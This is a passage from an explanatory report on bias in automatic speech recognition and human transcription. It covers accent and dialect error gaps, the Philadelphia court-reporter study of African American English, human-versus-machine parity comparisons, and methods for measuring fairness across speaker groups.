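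| Whisper-large-v3, the same sentences | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers of the nine systems. The gap between its error rates for Black and white speakers, in percentage points, is a little over half the 2020 gap on identical phrases, but the ratio between the two rates is 1.5 times as large. Black speakers now get far fewer wrong words per hundred than in 2020, though three times as many as white speakers reading the same sentence. The gap in points matters more for deciding whether a transcript is good enough to use, and the ratio matters more for judging who bears the remaining errors.

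OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 looks like the exception because it also did badly on white speakers, which brought the difference between its two rates within the margin of error. Its error rate for the worst group was 3.1 times its rate for the best group, so some other ethnic group had a WER of about 3.3%.

These results also come from read sentences in fairly clean recordings. Ginjala and colleagues used a different set of read clips, and on clean audio Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the most even error rates across accents of the nine models, between 4.4% and 8.0%. When they added background noise, its error rate for Indian-accented English rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its rate for Canadian English stayed around 4%. A police force that checks for error gaps between accents on clean recordings could therefore miss one that appears on body-camera audio.

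Larger models aren't reliably more accurate. Whisper's smallest tested version had a word error rate of 17.6% on Indian-accented speech, compared with 13.2% for the medium version and 19.0% for the largest, which was also the newest. Half of the largest version's errors on those clips were inserted words, many of them in loops of repeated text. It inserted words about ten times as often for Indian accents as for American ones.

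*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the gap in WER between accents shrank across sixteen systems released between October 2021 and November 2025. The systems were run on eight sets of recordings. Most of the speakers had English as a second language, and one set covered regional accents of the British Isles. The gap in each set was the difference between the WER for a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, and the WER for whichever other accent had the highest average. The mean gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish against southern British speakers, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented against American readers of *The Little Prince*. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, the British Isles recordings, it widened again with each of the latest releases, and the newest system had a gap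 of 9.2 points, the same as the four-year average. In the other, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented speakers still made ten more errors per hundred words on them than on Americans.

They also found that a new release can be much worse for one accent while barely changing for the standard one. When Meta released its model MMS in 2023, its WER on short English sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a language of Uganda, was 65 points higher than that of the previous Whisper version. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen (2025), which has a WER of about 5% on the Open ASR Leaderboard, was 6.7 points worse than the first Whisper on Cantonese-accented readers. The technical reports for these systems describe 61 evaluations on English test sets, but only 12 took any account of accent, so the rest couldn't show whether a model had got worse for a particular accent.

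The trend is probably less flat for a careful buyer than in this study. Picking the worst accent in each set measures the extreme, and several of the sixteen systems were built for purposes other than accurate English. MMS, for instance, was meant to cover over a thousand languages, and a buyer who needed English transcripts would have had little reason to choose it over Whisper. A comparison of only the best English system from each year might show more progress. But hospitals and courts do not always get the best system, and the study is strong evidence that waiting for the next release won't close the gap by itself.

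Everyday speech recognition products also differ widely in their error rates on accented speech. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports the average WER of seven products on four videos of people with non-standard American accents: 17% for Adobe, 18% for Whisper, between 19% and 20% for YouTube and Otter, 23% for Zoom, 25% for Apple and 31% for Google Meet. Four videos are far too few to rank the products, but the 14-point gap between the best and worst is about as large as the 2020 gap between Black and white speakers. An organization's choice of product may therefore matter as much to an accented speaker as several years of progress.

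*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that speakers of Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole may find that a system does not support their language, and WER can't measure this because there is no transcript to score.

### Pronunciation

Some errors follow directly from how a speaker pronounces a sound. Scott and colleagues marked eleven pronunciation features in their recordings and checked which ones occurred alongside errors. For Black speakers, the clearest links were with vowels, including keeping the vowels of "cot" and "caught" apart, which many Americans in the West do not do, and pronouncing "pen" like "pin". The researchers couldn't look inside the commercial systems, so they compared the sounds each person made with the dictionary pronunciation of the word the software wrote. This method assumes that a wrong word reflects a confused sound.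 When they listened to 200 of these errors, about 85% had the expected pronunciation in the audio. They conclude that pronunciation matters more than grammar, but the experiment could not have found otherwise, because people reading words in a fixed frame have no grammar to vary.

British results are similar. According to Harrington and colleagues, a 2025 study of Newcastle English by Serditova, Tang and Steffens traced most errors to pronunciation, mainly glottal stops (the catch in the throat that replaces the "t" in "butter"), vowels that stay steady where southern English has a glide, and vowels of a different quality. These features explained the errors better than the speaker's gender or age did. Harrington's earlier work found that the software did worse on West Yorkshire speakers than on speakers of Standard Southern British English. Most errors for the southern speakers were missing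 words, while most for the Yorkshire speakers were wrong words, often similar in sound, as when "I had a bit of dessert" became "I had a bit of Giza".

Accent and local vocabulary are hard to separate, because people with regional accents tend to talk about regional places. In the thirteen recordings from Bradford and Leicester, the software got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13. It turned "Gurmukhi", the script in which Sikh scripture is written, into "good monkey". It got "Gurdwara", a Sikh place of worship, right once in three attempts, so a user can't rule out errors on a word by checking that it is in the software's vocabulary.

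The pattern partly extends beyond English. *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021), a study of Dutch, found that the vowels software most often got wrong for non-native speakers were also among the worst for native speakers from several Dutch and Flemish regions. Feng and colleagues (2024) later studied Dutch and Mandarin and found that pronunciation differences explain only a fraction of the gaps in error rates between speaker groups.

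Recording equipment can also contribute to unequal error rates. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, cites evidence that telephone compression degrades women's voices more than men's. The 2020 finding that men had higher error rates than women may therefore not hold for emergency calls.

### Grammar

Many of the newest systems pass the audio to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which learns mostly from standard written English. Ginjala and colleagues expected that this might widen the gap for Black speakers, but it did not. Among the models with competitive accuracy, the one with the smallest ratio between its worst and best ethnic groups (2.3) used a large language model, while the three Whisper versions had ratios from 3.1 to 4.0. The concern remains unresolved, however, because audits of read speech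 can't test grammar. Everyone read the same sentences, so the language model never had to handle anything like "he a pastor".

Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested grammar in conversational speech, using 10,036 stretches from 223 CORAAL interviewees. They studied two features of AAE: leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", and shortening a pair of consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" becomes "tes'". The second also occurs in Appalachian and other American varieties. They compared how five older or smaller open systems handled speech with and without each feature, all of it from Black speakers.

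| System | WER on all the speech | Extra WER when "is" or "are" is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny (English) | 28.5% | 11.7 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1% | 13.0 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9% | 11.1 points |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours of training | 55.3% | 13.6 points |
| Kaldi, 250 hours of training | 56.4% | 9.7 points |

The shortened consonants added 3.2 points at most, and in four of the five systems the effect disappeared when the researchers counted each stretch of speech only once. The shortening mainly affected the word itself. The odds that a system transcribed the word exactly were between 1.2 and 2.2 times as high when the speaker pronounced both consonants. When a missing "is" and a shortened ending occurred together, their effects added up. The researchers had thought the combination might be worse than the sum, because errors can spread from one word to its neighbors.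 The data rule out only a large effect of this kind, and the combination could still be about four points worse than the sum.

When speakers leave out "is" or "are", WER may rise so much partly because of how it is calculated. One speaker in the sample said "They almost alike". If the software writes "They are almost alike", it has inserted one word into a three-word utterance, a WER of 33%, though it recognized every word the speaker said. WER doesn't distinguish this kind of change to the grammar from mishearing.

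The comparison probably also understates the effect of pronunciation. A program labeled whether the speaker had shortened the consonants in each word, and its labels matched one human coder's on 64% of words and another's on 41%. The two coders agreed with each other on only 60%. If many of the labels are wrong, each group contains words that belong in the other, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

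Differences in how often the features occur can reconcile these results with the 2020 audit. The 150 snippets that the linguist coded averaged 47 words, with 3.5 features of AAE pronunciation and 0.5 of AAE grammar per snippet. If each feature caused one error, grammar would account for about one point of the sixteen-point gap in WER and pronunciation for about seven. The real figures will differ, because one feature can spoil several words or none, and the coding does not cover rhythm or pitch. Still, grammatical features can badly damage a transcript where they occur while barely raising the average error rate. A speaker who often leaves out "is" will have a much worse transcript than the average for AAE speakers implies.

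Errors on rare constructions can also matter. Mojarad and Tang describe a 2020 study in which Martin and Tang found that Google's service and Mozilla's DeepSpeech made more errors on the habitual "be", and on the words around it, than on other uses of "be". "Be comin'" could come out as "became", which turns a habit into a single past event.

### Training data, and attempts to narrow the gap

The usual explanation for these differences in error rates is a lack of training data. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, a review of 44 papers by Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, describes AAE as scarce in the recordings that developers collect, or treated as one uniform dialect. It adds that the people who label the data may not know AAE, and that the test sets mostly reflect standard American English, so developers are unlikely to notice the resulting errors. AAE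 is also scarce in text. Research that Mojarad and Tang cite puts it at between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections used to train language models, and the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text remove AAE more often than mainstream American English.

Mojarad and Tang had planned to include a recognizer trained on audiobooks, but its output was unusable in trial runs on the AAE interviews. More training data of the same kind helped little. Their two Kaldi systems share a design, and the one with ten times as much training audio was only 1.1 points more accurate overall, with a larger penalty for a missing "is". The larger wav2vec 2.0 model was nearly six points more accurate than the smaller one, but its penalty was no smaller. The content of the recordings seems to matter more than the number of hours. Balanced data doesn't guarantee equal accuracy either,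 since a system for Irish that Lonergan and colleagues (2023) trained on equal amounts of each dialect still did better on some dialects than on others.

Adding the right recordings helps, and the clearest demonstration concerns second-language speakers. In *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of existing models, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, more specific set of recordings. Here, the recordings were conversations between people with many kinds of accent, which the researchers sorted into 26 groups.

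Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the average error over all the training clips, so an accent with few clips has little influence on the result. Swain and colleagues added an objective that looks only at the accent group with the highest error at that moment, and two smaller terms. One discourages overconfident predictions and the other rewards patterns that hold across groups. Their combined objective is roughly

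total = average error + error of the worst group + 0.06 × overconfidence + 0.01 × inconsistency between groups

In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the WER averaged across groups, with each group weighted equally. The second is the gap in points between the best and worst groups.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 58.3% / 114.0 | 26.7% / 30.1 | 24.1% / 30.8 |
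| Whisper medium | 61.1% / 92.6 | 31.8% / 47.6 | 28.2% / 35.3 |
| SeamlessM4T large | 65.3% / 52.7 | 29.4% / 43.3 | 27.1% / 37.6 |
| SeamlessM4T medium | 67.2% / 42.5 | 40.5% / 50.8 | 29.0% / 29.0 |

For the largest Whisper model, ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement. Adding the fairness terms lowered WER by another 2.6 points but left the gap between groups unchanged. The terms mattered more for SeamlessM4T medium, where ordinary fine-tuning had widened the gap and the combined objective narrowed it by more than twenty points. These results give buyers a reason to ask whether a developer has trained on speakers like theirs before asking how the developer trained the model.

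The starting gap of 114 points is possible only if at least one group had a WER above 114%, which takes a large number of inserted words. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the model inventing less text, rather than recognizing accents better. The researchers also trained and tested on parts of the same collection, so the models could pick up its transcription style, and the gains may be smaller on other recordings. After training, the best model still got about one word in four wrong, and its error rate was 31 points higher for its worst accent group than for its best. The combined objective did not improve the SeamlessM4T models' results for Urdu and Indian English.

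Accents from related languages also did not reliably have similar error rates. Romanian and Italian are closely related, yet the error rates for speakers with those accents were nearly 20 points apart, so a developer can't safely assume that good results for one accent carry over to a similar one.

Another idea is to make the model ignore accent. Parekh (2026), in *ACES*, tried this on a small wav2vec 2.0 model with 100 clips from each of seven accents. The model represents audio as long lists of numbers, and Parekh found eight combinations of those numbers from which a simple program could identify the speaker's accent 96% of the time. Halving the strength of these combinations during transcription raised the mean WER from 32.7% to 33.0%. It also widened the gap between the American speakers, who had the lowest rate, and the Indian speakers, who had the highest, from 21.3 to 21.7 points.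 The rate for Welsh speakers rose the most, by 0.7 points, while the rate for Americans barely changed. The gap should have narrowed if the model represented accent separately from the words.

Changes this small, from 700 clips and one small model, could be chance, so they don't prove that removing accent information does harm, but they are evidence against the idea that it helps. Parekh argues that some of the numbers that identify an accent also distinguish one vowel from another, so weakening them makes words harder to tell apart. That is plausible, since an accent consists largely of how a person pronounces vowels and consonants. A listener who knows that a speaker is from Newcastle can use that to work out which word a vowel belongs to, and a model probably needs the same information.

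## Error rates of human transcribers

Human transcribers, like machines, make more mistakes with some speakers than with others. The most detailed evidence for this comes from court reporters. It complicates the usual defense of machine transcripts, which is that a person would have made as many mistakes.

### The Philadelphia court reporters

For *Testifying While Black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues tested 27 working court reporters in Philadelphia, about a third of the city's official reporters. They included the one who wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood". All 27 had to be certified as 95% accurate, and Jones and Kalbfeld explain in a post with the same title that reporters earn this certification mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges.

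Nine native speakers of AAE, four women and five men from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City, each recorded 83 sentences. The researchers chose the sentences from real speech for their AAE features, of which there were 13. These included the habitual "be", the missing "is", the missing possessive in "where my baby pacifier at?", and a stressed "been", which puts an event well in the past. Some sentences combined several features, such as "She be talkin' 'bout 'why your door always locked?'", which means she often asks why the door is always locked.

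The reporters heard a warning tone, then the sentence twice, then ten seconds of silence. They wrote the sentence down as they would in court and then paraphrased it in "classroom English", which is not part of their job. They often spent the last five seconds of the silence waiting. The researchers mixed the voices and sentence types and played the recordings loudly. The reporters said the sound was better than in court and the voices were like those they hear there.

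The court reporters transcribed 59.5% of the sentences entirely correctly, and their average word accuracy was 82.9%. Accurso, in *Court Reporters Likely Fail to Accurately Transcribe Testimony*, gives a range from 58.4% for the least accurate reporter to 91.2% for the most accurate, so none reached 95%. In 701 of the 2,241 transcriptions (31%), the errors changed who did something, what they did, when, where, or the force of the statement. That is an average of about 26 of the 83 sentences each reporter heard, and about three in four of the transcriptions that contained any error.

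| Sentence | Meaning | What a reporter wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Mark sister friend been got married | Mark's sister's friend got married a long time ago | Wallets is the friend big |
| He a delivery man | He is a delivery man | he's Larry, man |
| He don't eat meat | He doesn't eat meat | He's bindling me |
| That cop partner been got transferred | That officer's partner got transferred a good while ago | That cop partner, Ben, got transferred |

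The example sentences that Jones and Kalbfeld list average about six words. If every word had an independent 17% chance of error, only about a third of six-word sentences would be error-free. The court reporters got a much larger share right, so their errors must have been concentrated in fewer sentences. The researchers classed 11% of the transcriptions as gibberish, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are Philly court reporters accurate with black dialect?* (2019).

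Readers can tell that gibberish is a transcription error, but they may miss an error that reads as a normal sentence. For example, "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred" names a man who doesn't exist and omits when the transfer happened. Some reporters also avoided writing the n-word, which AAE speakers can use to refer to themselves. In one test sentence it meant "I", and the speaker was saying that he had got home a long time ago. One reporter wrote "He got home", which would remove an alibi if the speaker were a suspect.

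The paraphrases were worse than the transcripts, with only 33% correct. The two skills were not closely linked. Some reporters wrote every word correctly and then misexplained the sentence, and a few explained it correctly after writing it down wrong. The paraphrase figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the record, but it matters because judges, lawyers and jurors have to understand what they hear, and they have less practice at listening closely. Even a perfect transcript could mislead a judge. At a workshop for Philadelphia judges after the study, Judge Kai Scott gave the example "She was there for a minute" and said that in Black communities "a minute" could be six hours (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019).

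About a quarter of the reporters were Black. They paraphrased significantly better than their colleagues, though neither group understood most of what it heard, and their transcripts were no more accurate. Gender, education and years on the job also made no significant difference to transcription. Jones and Kalbfeld suspect that neighborhood and attitudes to the dialect explain the result for Black reporters, who often volunteered that they "don't speak like that". The researchers also tested seven lawyers, three of whom spoke AAE, and the Black lawyers scored much higher than the others. The groups were so small that the researchers could have missed a modest advantage for Black reporters. Still, courts have little reason to expect from these results that hiring Black reporters alone would correct their transcripts. Jones and colleagues recommend testing every reporter on the dialect, which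 would measure the skill directly.

### What the test leaves open

After the results appeared, court reporters' associations wrote to the newspaper and to one of the researchers. *NCRA and PCRA respond to article on accuracy of transcription* (2019), in the profession's trade magazine, the JCR, describes the research as a study of selected sentences, taped and played to volunteers. That description is accurate, and the study's design limits its conclusions in several ways.

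The researchers selected the test sentences for their AAE features, so these features were far more frequent than in ordinary speech. In the interviews used for the 2020 audit of five speech recognition services, a linguist found about one feature of AAE grammar per hundred words. The Philadelphia sentences had at least one about every six words. The 31% error rate therefore applies to sentences like these, and the rate for a full day of testimony from an AAE speaker would probably be lower. The 31% figure is still the relevant one when a case depends on one such sentence.

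Playing the sentences in isolation probably made the reporters look worse than they are. Someone who has listened to a witness talk about Mark for ten minutes is unlikely to write "Wallets". Context helps less when the wrong version is also plausible, as with "Ben".

The reporters also couldn't ask a speaker to repeat anything, though the recordings partly made up for this by saying everything twice, which a witness doesn't normally do. Philadelphia's rules tell reporters to ask when in doubt, but many told the researchers that they felt discouraged from doing so, and Accurso writes that courts often admonish those who do. Reporters also have to notice a problem before they can ask about it, and one who has mistakenly written "Ben" has no reason to interrupt. A right to ask would therefore probably remove more of the obvious errors, such as gibberish, than of the plausible ones.

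A sample of one-third of the official reporters is large enough to support conclusions about Philadelphia, but reporters in other cities could be more or less accurate. Jones and colleagues attribute part of the reporters' difficulty to accents that residential segregation has produced in Philadelphia, and reporters elsewhere may hear more or less AAE in daily life.

The main weakness of the design is that it did not test the reporters on standard English. The 95% accuracy on their certificates comes from a different test, with different material. Some of the 17% word error would probably remain if the same reporters heard isolated sentences in standard English, so the study shows that they do badly on AAE but not how much worse they do than on standard English.

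### The same content in two dialects

Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, makes that comparison for private transcription companies, to which American lawyers send recordings of interviews and even of court proceedings that no stenographer attended. As a law student, Walker planned to have native speakers read the same content in different dialects and to send the recordings to the companies, as he explained in the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Student Fellow Project*. Because the content is the same, any difference in errors has to come from the way the speakers talk.

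Walker compared human and AI transcripts and found that both contained more mistakes when the speaker used Black English, his term for AAE, than when the speaker used Standard American English. Many of the mistakes changed or obscured the meaning in ways that mattered legally. The *Introduction* to the book that contains his chapter (Grieshofer and Haworth, 2026) attributes the mistakes to unfamiliarity with the dialect's sounds, grammar and vocabulary, and with typical names. Some transcripts added people to the scene who did not exist. This can happen when a transcriber mishears an unfamiliar piece of grammar as a name, as with the Philadelphia "Ben".

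Walker's primer for attorneys, *Black English for Lawyers*, includes an example from 2015 in which a man said "I'm fitna be admitted", meaning that he was about to be admitted to jail. The police transcript read "I'm fit to be admitted", which instead describes his condition. The primer also lists words that can sound alike in AAE, such as "fault" and "fought", or "told" and "toe", so a transcriber must choose between them by context.

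Even light tidying can change the meaning of a transcript. According to Walker, "tryna" often expresses wanting or intending. In "We was tryna break in, but I left before they did", it describes a plan that the speaker abandoned. A transcriber who changes "tryna" to "trying to", as they might change "gonna" to "going to", makes the sentence sound like a confession to attempted burglary.

The recordings of Black English came from male speakers, and Walker states his wider conclusion on the condition that the results generalize. His result agrees with the Philadelphia study's central finding that paid human transcribers had trouble with the dialect. He also found that replacing the human service with the AI service did not remove the error gap.

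### How much careful transcribers disagree

Researchers who build speech recognizers have measured human accuracy mostly on recorded phone calls. For years they cited a human WER of 4%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced the figure to a "personal communication" and measured human performance themselves.

Microsoft sent recordings every week to a commercial transcription company, where one transcriber wrote each text from scratch and another corrected it. One week, Microsoft researchers included two standard test sets without telling the transcribers, to see how professionals did on a normal working day. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and family talk about whatever they like. The transcribers' word error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's system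 scored 5.8% and 11.0%, and the researchers announced that it had reached human parity. They also warned against citing a single human error rate, since the transcribers' rate on CallHome was almost twice their rate on Switchboard.

Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM thought the human error rates looked high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they hired three transcribers, whom their supplier had picked for good past work, and a senior colleague to check the transcripts. The three listened to the recordings three or four times and spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech.

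| Transcriber | Strangers on a set topic | Friends and family |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's supplier, normal work | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's least accurate transcriber, before checking | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| IBM's most accurate transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On the family calls, Microsoft's system, which the company had declared equal to a person, made far more errors than any of IBM's transcribers. IBM's own system made half again as many errors as the best of them. The human error rates on these calls were 6.8% for IBM's best transcriber and 11.3% for Microsoft's transcribers, probably because IBM's transcriber dropped far fewer words. The test on calls between strangers favored the machines because, as Saon and colleagues point out, 36 of its 40 speakers also appeared in the training data, some in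 as many as eight conversations. A recognizer in a courtroom will almost never have trained on the witness's voice.

Human error rates depend as much on how carefully people work as on who they are. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% for very careful transcription of phone conversations and 9.6% for quick transcription. Among the careful transcribers, 95% of disagreements were "judgment calls" about contractions, hesitations, and fast or unclear speech. A WER of around 4% on phone conversations is therefore close to the limit of what the measure can detect.

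Newer work on African American English (AAE) found much more disagreement. Heuser and colleagues compared four human transcripts, which differed by 10% to 20%. Some of that is probably because the linguists had access to each whole recording, while the commercial transcribers each received only a section.

In November 2026, the leading recognizer had error rates of 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech. Microsoft's and IBM's human transcribers had about the same range a decade earlier, on different recordings. It is now reasonable to believe that a machine transcribes an average speaker of American English on a clear phone line about as accurately as a professional doing routine work.

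### "As accurate as a person"

A good average error rate doesn't justify replacing human transcribers with a speech recognizer if the recognizer is worse than they are for some group of speakers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tests a recognizer against its human transcribers, and that one word in ten in the test comes from speakers of African American English (AAE).

| | Standard English speakers | AAE speakers | Company's test (10% AAE) | A court with 50% AAE |
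|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5% | 15% | 6.0% | 10% |
| Machine | 3% | 25% | 5.2% | 14% |

The company can truthfully report that the machine made fewer errors overall than its staff. But in a court where half the words come from speakers of African American English (AAE), the machine would make clearly more errors than the staff, and only the AAE speakers would be transcribed less accurately. Comparing error rates for each speaker group shows this problem, which an overall average hides.

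The people and the machine also have to transcribe the same speech. Comparisons across existing studies can make either look twice as good as the other. The Philadelphia court reporters got about 17% of words wrong, while Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR got 8.5% wrong for Black speakers in the 2026 tests by Ginjala and colleagues. But those speakers read the same sentences as everyone else in the dataset, while the Philadelphia sentences were full of AAE grammar. The five services in the 2020 audit averaged 35% for Black speakers, about twice the court reporters' rate, but the audit used excerpts from unscripted interviews, while the reporters heard single sentences read aloud, each played twice. Walker's design avoids both problems.

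A comparison between human transcribers and a machine can be unfair even when both receive the same audio. Xiong and colleagues gave their transcribers the same short clips as the machine, with only one speaker's side of the call. This made the voices easier to separate, but the transcribers couldn't hear the other half of the conversation. A court reporter sits in the room, hears the question before the answer, and can at least in principle ask the witness to repeat an answer. Software meant to replace that reporter is fairly compared with the reporter's finished work under those conditions, while software meant to replace a transcription company is fairly compared with the work of someone transcribing a recording.

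Some recordings are also much worse than any in these tests. Harrington (2024), a doctoral thesis on forensic transcripts, notes that juries often receive transcripts to help them understand poor-quality recordings. Parity between humans and machines on clear phone calls is not evidence of parity on recordings like these.

Transcribers with equal error rates can also make different kinds of errors. Xiong and colleagues found that human transcribers and their speech recognition system made broadly the same kinds of mistakes, except with acknowledgments like "uh-huh" and hesitations like "um". Confusing the two hardly matters in a casual phone call, but when a detective has just asked a suspect whether he was there, it could turn a pause into an admission.

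A deeper objection is that human transcribers are also less accurate for some groups than others. A machine that matched the Philadelphia reporters exactly, group by group and on identical audio, would pass every test described so far while altering the substance of nearly a third of the AAE sentences in the sample. Parity would preserve the existing error gap and make it look like an approved standard. The same people may get worse transcripts from both humans and machines. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), a follow-up to the Microsoft study, reports that human and machine error rates were correlated across speakers.

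A speaker gains nothing when a court rejects a machine and keeps an equally inaccurate human transcriber. In some courts, the alternative to a machine is often no transcript. California prohibits electronic recording in many civil cases, and because of a shortage of court reporters, about 72% of those cases had no verbatim record between April 2023 and June 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal (2026). A flawed transcript is usually better than none for someone who wants to appeal.

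That reply is a persuasive argument for switching but a much weaker reason to trust the result, because a transcript that is no worse than before can still be too inaccurate to rely on. It is also a stronger argument for recording than for automatic transcription. North Dakota stopped using stenographers in 2026 and now records all its proceedings. If a witness there disputes the transcript, someone who knows the dialect can listen to the recording, whether a person or software wrote the transcript.

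Current human performance is a poor standard for machines because people can improve. In IBM's experiment, every transcriber's error rate fell after a senior colleague checked the work. All the Philadelphia reporters said they wanted to get better at transcribing AAE, and Jones has since helped a company develop dialect training for transcribers. If such training works, a machine has to match a trained transcriber who has a recording and time to check it. Neither Microsoft nor IBM tested its system against such transcribers on AAE.

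## Measuring accuracy for groups of speakers

An overall score can hide a group that a system serves badly. Group scores can mislead too, and the published ones often contradict each other. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of who gets less accurate transcripts. Some researchers found higher error rates for women than for men, others found lower ones, and a few found both, depending on which women they tested. Most found that non-native speakers fare worse than native speakers, but some found the reverse. Results for older adults vary as widely. Researchers seem to agree only about children, for whom the software makes more mistakes.

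Differences between systems probably explain only part of the disagreement, because systems tested on the same recordings mostly do badly on the same groups. Herron and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to method. To compare a system's accuracy across groups, researchers have to choose a measure, a way of averaging, a number of speakers and which factors to hold constant, and each choice can change the result.

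### Five measures of one difference

The error gap is one group's WER minus another's, in percentage points. The ratio is one WER divided by the other. Relative error compares a group with everyone in the test:

relative error = (group's WER − overall WER) / overall WER

The worst-group score is the highest WER of any group. The last measure is the share of a group's recordings whose WER exceeds a failure threshold, such as 50%. The table uses invented numbers for two systems transcribing speech from two groups of equal size.

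| Measure | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER, first group | 3% | 8% | A |
| WER, second group (the worst-group score) | 9% | 15% | A |
| Error gap | 6 points | 7 points | A |
| Ratio | 3.0 | 1.9 | B |
| Relative error, second group | +50% | +30% | B |
| Second group's recordings above 50% WER | 5% | 2% | B |

System B has a better ratio and relative error because it makes more mistakes with the first group, which does not help the second. Its smaller share of failed recordings is an advantage, however. A court that relies on one recording per case might accept more errors in the typical transcript to get fewer unusable ones.

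The gap and the ratio can also move in opposite directions in real systems. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, tested a Meta model trained on 29,800 hours of transcribed video and a larger one trained on over two million hours, most of it transcribed by other software. The gap between the income groups with the highest and lowest error rates was 3.14 percentage points for the first model and 1.88 for the larger one, but the ratio rose from 1.45 to 1.61. The larger model was more accurate for every income group, so it is hard to call this a loss, even though the disparity grew when measured as a ratio.

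The size of a percentage gap also depends on which group's rate is the divisor. Veliche and colleagues divide the difference by the higher rate. Whisper's WER on their data was 7.91% for men and 3.86% for women, which they report as a gap of 51%. Dividing by the women's rate instead would give a gap of 105%. Health researchers have the same difficulty with disease rates, and *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* notes that reviews typically recommend giving both the difference and the ratio.

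A single fairness score can help buyers compare systems, but it can also hide poor accuracy. *FairLENS* (Wang, Cusick and colleagues, 2024), a study by the body-camera maker Axon and two universities, averages the absolute differences between each group's WER and the system's overall WER. A system that got 40% of the words wrong for everyone would have a perfect score of zero. Lin and colleagues warn of the same problem with gap measures in general, since a narrow gap isn't fair if accuracy is poor for all. Wang and colleagues therefore plotted their measure against overall WER. Of the twelve systems they tested on recordings of single speakers, one from Rev had the most even error rates, though not by a statistically significant margin, and one from Truleo had the lowest average error rate.

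A much less accurate system can get a better fairness score. In *ASR-FAIRBENCH*, Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper's smallest version, with a WER of 24%, a fairness score of 64.78. The medium version, with a WER of 6%, scored 56.57. Their published formula gives 100 points to the group with the lowest error rate and 0 to the group with the highest, however far apart the rates are. A penalty then lowers the score if the difference is statistically significant. Significance depends on sample size, so testing more speakers could lower a system's score even if the system hasn't changed. Their final ranking also accounts for WER and puts the medium version first.

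### Averaging by speaker

Test sets usually contain many clips from each speaker, but rarely the same number. Suppose a group has five speakers. Four record 10 clips each, with a WER of 10%, and the fifth records 160 clips, with a WER of 40%. The average over all 200 clips is 34%. Averaging each speaker's clips first, and then averaging the five speakers, gives a WER of 16%. If every speaker in a second group has a WER of 20%, averaging by clip makes the first group look 14 points worse than the second, while averaging by speaker makes it look 4 points better.

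Herron and colleagues recommend averaging by speaker so that talkative people don't count more than others. In such a small group, though, the fifth speaker still raises the average from 10% to 16%.

Speakers are also the right unit for judging whether a gap could be due to chance. Clips from one person share a voice, an accent and often a microphone, so 200 clips from five people are much weaker evidence than 200 clips from 200 people. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021) illustrates the problem using LibriSpeech audiobook recordings. The system's WER for men was 0.86 times its WER for women on the clean test set and 1.34 times on the harder one. When the clips were treated as independent, both differences were statistically significant, so the same system appeared to be worse for women on one test set and worse for men on the other.

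The two test sets contain 40 and 33 speakers. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a model that allows for differences between individuals:

log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect

The model estimates how much speakers vary within a group, and a difference between groups counts as significant only if this variation is unlikely to explain it. The confidence intervals, which show the range of ratios compatible with the data, widened to 0.67–1.14 and 0.93–1.76. Both include 1, the ratio for no difference, so neither result was still significant. Some of the contradictory findings about women may have arisen in the same way.

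They also simulated two groups of speakers with identical true error rates, each with 5,000 clips from 100 people who differed widely from one another. Treating clips as independent produced a false finding of a difference 42.6% of the time, against 5.2% with the speaker model and a correct rate of 5%. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) describes a simpler remedy, which estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data in whole blocks of clips instead of single clips. A block can be everything that one speaker recorded.

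### How many speakers are enough

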